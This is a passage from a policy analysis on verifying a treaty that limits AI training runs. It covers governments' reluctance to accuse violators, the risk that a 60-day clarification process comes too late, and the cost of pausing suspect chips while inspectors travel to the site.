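Written thresholds would help only if governments acted on them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The record is more mixed, though. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union loudly and often, sometimes on weak evidence. A government has less reason to stay silent if it can ask a routine question than if its only option is to declare the treaty broken.

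The main weakness of going step by step is delay. In the 60 days the chemical weapons process allows for clarification, 4,000 H100s could finish about eight forbidden runs. Daley says a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a rapid challenge process and consequences agreed in advance.

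The operator could pause the suspicious chips before the inspection instead of after it, for, say, three days while inspectors travelled to the site. The parties would compensate the operator if the inspectors found nothing. At the earlier illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, pausing 4,000 chips would cost about $860,000. If only one flag in 32 was correct, as with the classifier, the verifier would spend about $28 million on pauses for each violation it caught. That is cheap if the violation is dangerous, but a hospital that lost its service for three days might not consider a refund enough.
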